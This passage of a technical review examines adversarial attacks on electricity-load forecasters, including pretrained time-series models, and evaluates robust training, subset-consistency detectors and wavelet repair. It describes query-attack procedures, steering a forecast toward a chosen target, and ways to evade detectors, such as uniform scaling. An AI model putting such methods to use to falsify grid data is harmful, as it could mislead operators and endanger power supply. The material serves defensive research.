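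Part of the doubling may be unrelated to robustness, because a forecaster trained on ordinary forecast error without attacks would also have ignored the high cost of shortages. The comparison does not include such a forecaster. The finding that training with a = 0.5 gives protection at almost no extra cost is also uncertain. When Xu and colleagues repeated that training with 3% attacks, the cost was 228 without an attack and 977 under a 2% attack, both higher than in the table.

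They also trained models against errors in the operator's data on how readily each line carries power. None of these models was trained on altered weather inputs, yet one kept the cost of a 1% weather attack to 399, lower than any model in the table. It probably learned to schedule more power than was likely to be needed, which helps against any kind of shortage. If so, an operator might get much of the benefit by adding a fixed margin to an ordinary forecast, and a future test could use that as a baseline.

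A forecast trained to minimize one user's costs may also be unsuitable for others. The 110 MW forecast in the earlier example suits an operator who fears shortages but would mislead a trader who wanted to know the likely load.

All the costs under attack in the table come from gradient attacks. For 15 examples, Xu and colleagues also calculated the exact worst-case weather data by writing the network and both optimisation programs as one mixed-integer program. These exact attacks led to higher costs than attacks using 30 gradient steps. Robust training also lowered the exact worst-case cost, which is good evidence that the improvement doesn't come from gradient masking.

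### Computing cost and later work

Every training step involves solving both optimisation programs, which together have over 60 variables and 150 constraints even on this small grid. Adding attacks would normally multiply the computation. Xu and colleagues avoided this by using each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the network's weights, so robust training needed no more passes through the model than ordinary training on cost. The exact check was too slow to run on more than a few examples.

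Later work has focused on larger grids and other kinds of uncertainty. Xu, Chu and Teng (*Learning-Augmented Power System Operations*, 2025) tested a wider framework on grids of up to 300 buses and proposed a new robust training method for grid data that operators learn only after scheduling. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict a range of possible outcomes, then chose the best decision for the worst outcome in that range. Their guarantee comes from conformal calibration, which assumes that new data resemble past data, and an attacker can break that assumption.

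*Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) describes scaling as a recurring bottleneck for training on battery decisions, and reports that one group has addressed it by retraining a pre-trained forecaster on cost. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) also aims to reduce the computation such training requires. Unit commitment is harder still because its on-or-off decisions leave no useful gradient. Some researchers therefore train a second network to estimate the cost of a forecast and use its gradients instead. An attacker could exploit any difference between that estimate and the real cost.

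## Trials of detection and repair for pretrained forecasting models

A company that uses TimeGPT sends its recent readings to the developer's server and gets a forecast back. It never receives the model's weights, so it can't retrain the model to resist attacks. Randomised smoothing works without the weights, but each smoothed forecast might take 100 noisy ones. For their tests, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, paid $99 a month for 10,000 requests to TimeGPT. If each forecast takes one request, that is enough to run 13 hourly feeds for a month without smoothing, or one hourly feed for about four days with it.

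Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets a company retrain the models. *SIFT* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune such a model on adversarial perturbations. But Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* that adding such a defence to a model like TimeGPT would often take months of computing. They suggest filtering or checking the inputs instead.

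### Attacks that only need queries

Liu and colleagues attacked three kinds of model. TimeGPT was trained only on time series. LLMTime writes readings as digits and prompts a general language model, such as GPT-4, to continue them. TimeLLM adds a small trained module that converts readings into a form an existing language model can process.

The attacker requests a forecast, adds a small random change to every reading, and requests another. If the second forecast is closer than the first to a chosen target (here, random noise), the attacker moves each reading by 2% of the dataset's average in the direction of its random change. Otherwise, the attacker moves each reading by the same amount in the opposite direction.

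As the formula stands, the attacker can only choose between a random pattern and the same pattern with its signs reversed. In the example with 24 temperatures, that would shift the forecast by about 39 MW on average, compared with 240 MW for a fully calculated attack.

On two sets of readings from electricity transformers, the attack raised the mean absolute error by 15% to 22% for LLMTime with GPT-4, and by 22% to 23% for TimeLLM. It raised TimeGPT's error by only 3% to 5%, about the same as for two ordinary networks trained on the data. Liu and colleagues conclude that models based on language models are generally less robust than others, but TimeGPT's results on the energy data don't support that. On exchange rates, though, TimeGPT's error rose by 51%.

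### How six pretrained models compare

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six models on eight datasets, three of them from the energy sector. They used a white-box attack (PGD) and a query attack that tries one small change at a time and keeps those that increase the error. The table shows the error each attack added as a multiple of the model's ordinary error, so 1.0 means the error doubled.

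| Model | Electricity use, white-box | Electricity use, queries | Solar output, white-box | Solar output, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 | – | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.53 | – | 1.64 |

*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) describes how Chronos converts readings into tokens, much as a language model does with words. This blocks ordinary gradient calculations, so Chronos has no white-box result. TimeMoE's results suggest gradient masking, since an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as much damage as one who can only send queries.

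TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable, although it was among the most accurate on unaltered data. Its ordinary error on electricity use was 27% of consumption, so the white-box attack would have raised the error to more than seven times consumption. No operator would act on such a forecast. The query attack is more worrying because its error of about 66% was more believable.

The attacks were also large. Zhang and colleagues limit changes to the input by multiplying its variance by a budget of 0.25 to 1, so the limit depends on the unit of measurement. For a load with a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts, a budget of 0.25 allows changes of 25 kilowatts if the data are in kilowatts, but only 0.025 kilowatts if they are in megawatts. If the researchers standardised the data first, the limit was 0.25 to 1 standard deviations, which is 2.5 to 10 times the limit that Kortmann and Cramer considered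 stealthy.

An attacker can also steer a model's forecast toward a chosen target. When the target was half the ordinary forecast, the query attack moved TimesFM's forecast about 61% of the way there, averaged over budgets and datasets. At that average, a load forecast of 8,000 MW would fall to about 5,600 MW. The same attack moved Chronos's forecasts slightly away from the target.

The most recent readings had the most influence on the forecast. Longer histories made the attacks more effective. Zhang and colleagues consider this a particular concern for models such as Moirai that depend on long histories. In one white-box test that altered half the readings, extending the history from 128 to 512 readings raised the error more than sevenfold. A user who wants robustness may therefore prefer a shorter history, although this makes forecasts from unaltered data somewhat less accurate.

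### Forecasting from parts of the history

Pretrained models accept histories of different lengths, and Ma and colleagues built a detector around this. An attacker calculates a perturbation for the full history, so it should work less reliably on part of it. The detector works as follows:

1. Split the history into shorter samples, for example the odd-numbered and the even-numbered hours.
2. Ask the model for a forecast from each sample.
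3. Calculate the correlation between the forecasts, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.
4. Flag the history as suspicious if the correlation is below a threshold.

Suppose the odd hours give a forecast of 50, 60 and 70 MW and the even hours give 52, 61 and 69 MW. The correlation is above 0.99. If the even hours instead give 66, 58 and 62 MW, the correlation is −0.5, and the detector raises an alarm.

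Engineers can set the threshold without any examples of attacks. In one test with TimeGPT, Ma and colleagues calculated the correlation for each of 66 unaltered 480-hour histories and used the second-lowest value, 0.915, as the threshold. One of the 66 fell below it, so the preset false-alarm rate was 1.5%. They then tried the detector on 66 new histories and an attacked version of each, and it raised one false alarm and missed two attacks.

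The next table shows the results for all three models, with preset false-alarm rates between 0.7% and 1.5%. TimeGPT's results are given as ranges because the researchers tried three sample lengths.

| Data | TimeGPT, false alarms | TimeGPT, missed | TimeLLM, false alarms | TimeLLM, missed | TimesFM, false alarms | TimesFM, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers, China | 0–4.5% | 0–3.0% | 7.2% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
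| Consumption, Romania | 0% | 3.7–7.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Consumption, Northern Illinois | 0.7–5.2% | 0.7–4.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

These are good results for a method that needs no retraining, but the samples were small. With TimeGPT on the Romanian data, the method raised no false alarms in 82 histories, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. The attacks may also have been easier to detect than a careful attacker's would be. Ma and colleagues give the attacks' size as 0.2, without a unit. If the unit is standard deviations, that is twice Kortmann and Cramer's limit.

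Ma and colleagues examined attacks that the detector had missed. About 30% had not made the forecast worse, but others had, and one tripled the error. White-box attacks on TimesFM did more damage than the query attack, but the detector caught at least 99% of them.

Checking inputs this way takes extra requests. If each feed needs three short samples and one full forecast every hour, the $99 plan would cover three feeds instead of 13.

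### An attacker who knows the method

Ma and colleagues argue that the defender can protect the detector by randomly varying the sample length and the choice of forecasts to compare. Four samples give six pairs of forecasts, and there are 63 ways to choose one or more pairs. But an attacker who makes all six pairs agree will evade detection whichever pairs the defender chooses.

To test the detector against such an attacker, they altered only 40% of the readings, so that the perturbation no longer depended on the whole history. The detector missed 1.0% of these attacks, compared with 1.9% of ordinary ones. This is weak evidence that it can withstand such an attacker, because the simulated attacker did not try to keep the forecasts consistent. In a better test, the attacker would penalise disagreement between the forecasts when calculating the perturbation, much as Liang and colleagues' attacker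 did with a detector for wind data.

A simpler attack might also evade the detector. If an attacker raises every reading by 10%, every short sample is 10% too high as well, so the forecasts should still agree. Anand and Pappas's scaling attack works this way, but nobody has tried it on this detector.

Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, ran a more demanding test on a different detector, which used TimesFM to predict each sensor's next reading and raised an alarm if the real readings were too far from the predictions. In a simulation of a weight on a spring, an attacker who evaded only a conventional detector shifted the estimate of the system's state by 0.637. An attacker who could query the TimesFM detector, and had to evade both detectors, shifted it by only 0.007. However, the test had only ten trials, and the attacker's search stopped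 after 20 steps.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

An hourly feed needs 24 checks a day, so a false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can create a lot of work.

| False-alarm rate | One hourly feed | A thousand hourly meters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | One in about 2.7 years | 1 a day |
| 1% | One in about 4 days | 240 a day |
| 7.2%, the highest in Ma and colleagues' main tests | 1.7 a day | About 1,730 a day |

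One false alarm every four days is manageable for a factory with a single price or load feed. A utility with a thousand meters would get 240 false alarms a day, which would take 20 hours of staff time at five minutes each.

Most alarms would also be false. If attackers altered one history in 10,000, a thousand meters would produce 2.4 altered histories a day. Even a detector that caught all of them would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

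Reducing false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about 0.004%, or one in 24,000. Engineers can't set a threshold that precisely with 66 clean histories. They would need at least 24,000, and preferably several times as many.

In practice, alarms would also come in clusters. Each hourly history of 480 readings shares 479 with the one before it, so one odd reading could trigger alarms for hours. A storm or public holiday could affect hundreds of meters at once, and staff would get most of their false alarms on days when they were already busy.

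### Repairing the input

Shi and colleagues combine a detector with a repair step, because an operator still needs a forecast after rejecting an input. Six small models score the input using different evidence, such as the time of day, the shape of the forecast, and how well the forecasting model predicts the latest part of the history from the earlier part. A coordinator combines their scores and accepts or rejects the input. Unlike Ma and colleagues' threshold, this detector learns from labelled examples of attacks.

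Shi and colleagues measure detection by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught). Their best version, built around TimeLLM, scored between 0.92 and 1.00 across three datasets and two kinds of attack. The versions built around TimesFM scored 0.78 to 0.79 on two of the datasets under the query attack. Half of the test inputs were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.67.

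In a separate comparison, their best detector caught 96.2% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, for an F1 score of 0.965. If only one input in a thousand were an attack, its F1 score would fall to 0.08 because most of its alarms would be false.

The repair step uses a wavelet transform, which separates a series into a slow trend and faster fluctuations. The simplest version replaces each pair of readings with their average and half their difference. Readings of 52 and 48 become an average of 50 and a half-difference of 2. Reducing the half-difference by 1.5, to 0.5, and reversing the calculation gives 50.5 and 49.5. The same reduction turns 70 and 50 into 68.5 and 51.5, so large, genuine swings mostly remain. Repeating the process on the averages smooths slower fluctuations.

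Shi and colleagues use four such levels and more elaborate wavelets. To decide how much to shrink each level, they search the customer's clean records for the period most similar to the suspicious one, then choose the shrinkage that brings the two closest together. The clean period guides the repair but does not replace the new data. If no clean period is similar enough, the system skips the repair and assumes demand will stay as it was.

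They measure an input's distortion by dividing its squared error by the squared deviation of the true data from its average, so a flat line at that average would score 1.

| Data | Attack | Before repair | After repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regions | Queries | 2.42 | 1.58 | 35% |
| US regions | Generated anomalies | 11.54 | 1.92 | 83% |
| Romania | Queries | 2.52 | 1.64 | 35% |
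| Romania | Generated anomalies | 9.52 | 1.77 | 81% |

Even after an 83% reduction in distortion, the repaired input was further from the true data than a flat line would have been. The attacks were also large. A distortion of 2.42 corresponds to typical changes of about 1.6 standard deviations, so the high detection scores may not apply to small perturbations. On a third dataset of individual customers, the distortion was still 88 or more after repair, perhaps because some customers' consumption barely varied and the measure divides by that variation.

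Repair brought TimeLLM's forecasts 39% to 89% closer to those from unaltered data, but TimesFM's only 9% to 45% closer. The method mainly removes rapid fluctuations, so it would probably leave a slow ramp or a uniform 10% increase in place.

Detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst, on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. Shi and colleagues compare this with a 16-millisecond limit from IEEE 1646, a standard for delivering messages in substations. The worst case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds to transmit the message. But a utility can wait much longer than 16 milliseconds for an hourly demand forecast, so speed is unlikely to keep it from using the method.

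### Heatwaves, faults and other true changes

A heatwave can push demand beyond anything in a customer's records, and a detector may wrongly flag the data as an attack. Rejecting the data could then do more harm than having no detector. If peak demand rises from 8,000 to 9,000 MW and the system still forecasts 8,000 MW, the forecast is 1,000 MW too low on a day when the grid may have little spare capacity.

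Shi and colleagues tested their repair step in unusual conditions but don't specify which rare events they included. The last column shows how often a repair increased the forecast error by more than 1%.

| Conditions | Rejected inputs repaired | Distortion removed | Repairs that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same season as the records | 94% | 62% | 2.1% |
| Different season | 73% | 43% | 8.4% |
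| Rare events | 55% | 29% | 9.7% |

Repair was thus least effective when the data were most unusual. The check for a similar past period did limit the damage, cutting the share of harmful repairs from 5.4% to 2.1% in ordinary conditions.

Ma and colleagues' detector may cope better with a heatwave that has lasted several days, because both the odd and even hours contain the higher demand. The first hours of a heatwave are riskier because a sample of every fourth hour may contain one hot hour or none, so the forecasts could disagree without an attack. Ma and colleagues did not test this.

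In tests, a threshold that engineers update as new data arrive reduced missed attacks by one to three percentage points. Each update adds the scores of accepted histories and drops the oldest scores. If the threshold is always the second-lowest score, it can only rise, because the detector never adds a score below it. Over time, the detector would become less tolerant of unusual but genuine data. In the Northern Illinois test, false alarms rose from 1.0% to 2.9%.

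Anand and colleagues' detector has a similar problem. It adds new readings to TimesFM's history only when there is no alarm, which keeps false data out. But after a lasting change in demand, TimesFM would keep predicting the old level and the alarms could continue indefinitely.

Equipment faults can also look like attacks. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models on simulated faults, including sensor errors that spread to other readings. Pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data but the most fragile when faults changed how the data behaved over time or how series related to one another. An alarm about a broken sensor is therefore useful even when there has been no attack.

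An operator could tell a heatwave from an attack by comparing meters with one another and with an independent temperature reading. A heatwave raises demand across a whole city, while an attacker who controls 20 meters can falsify only those 20. This comparison would not help with a home with a newly installed heat pump, because its consumption really has changed and its neighbours' has not.
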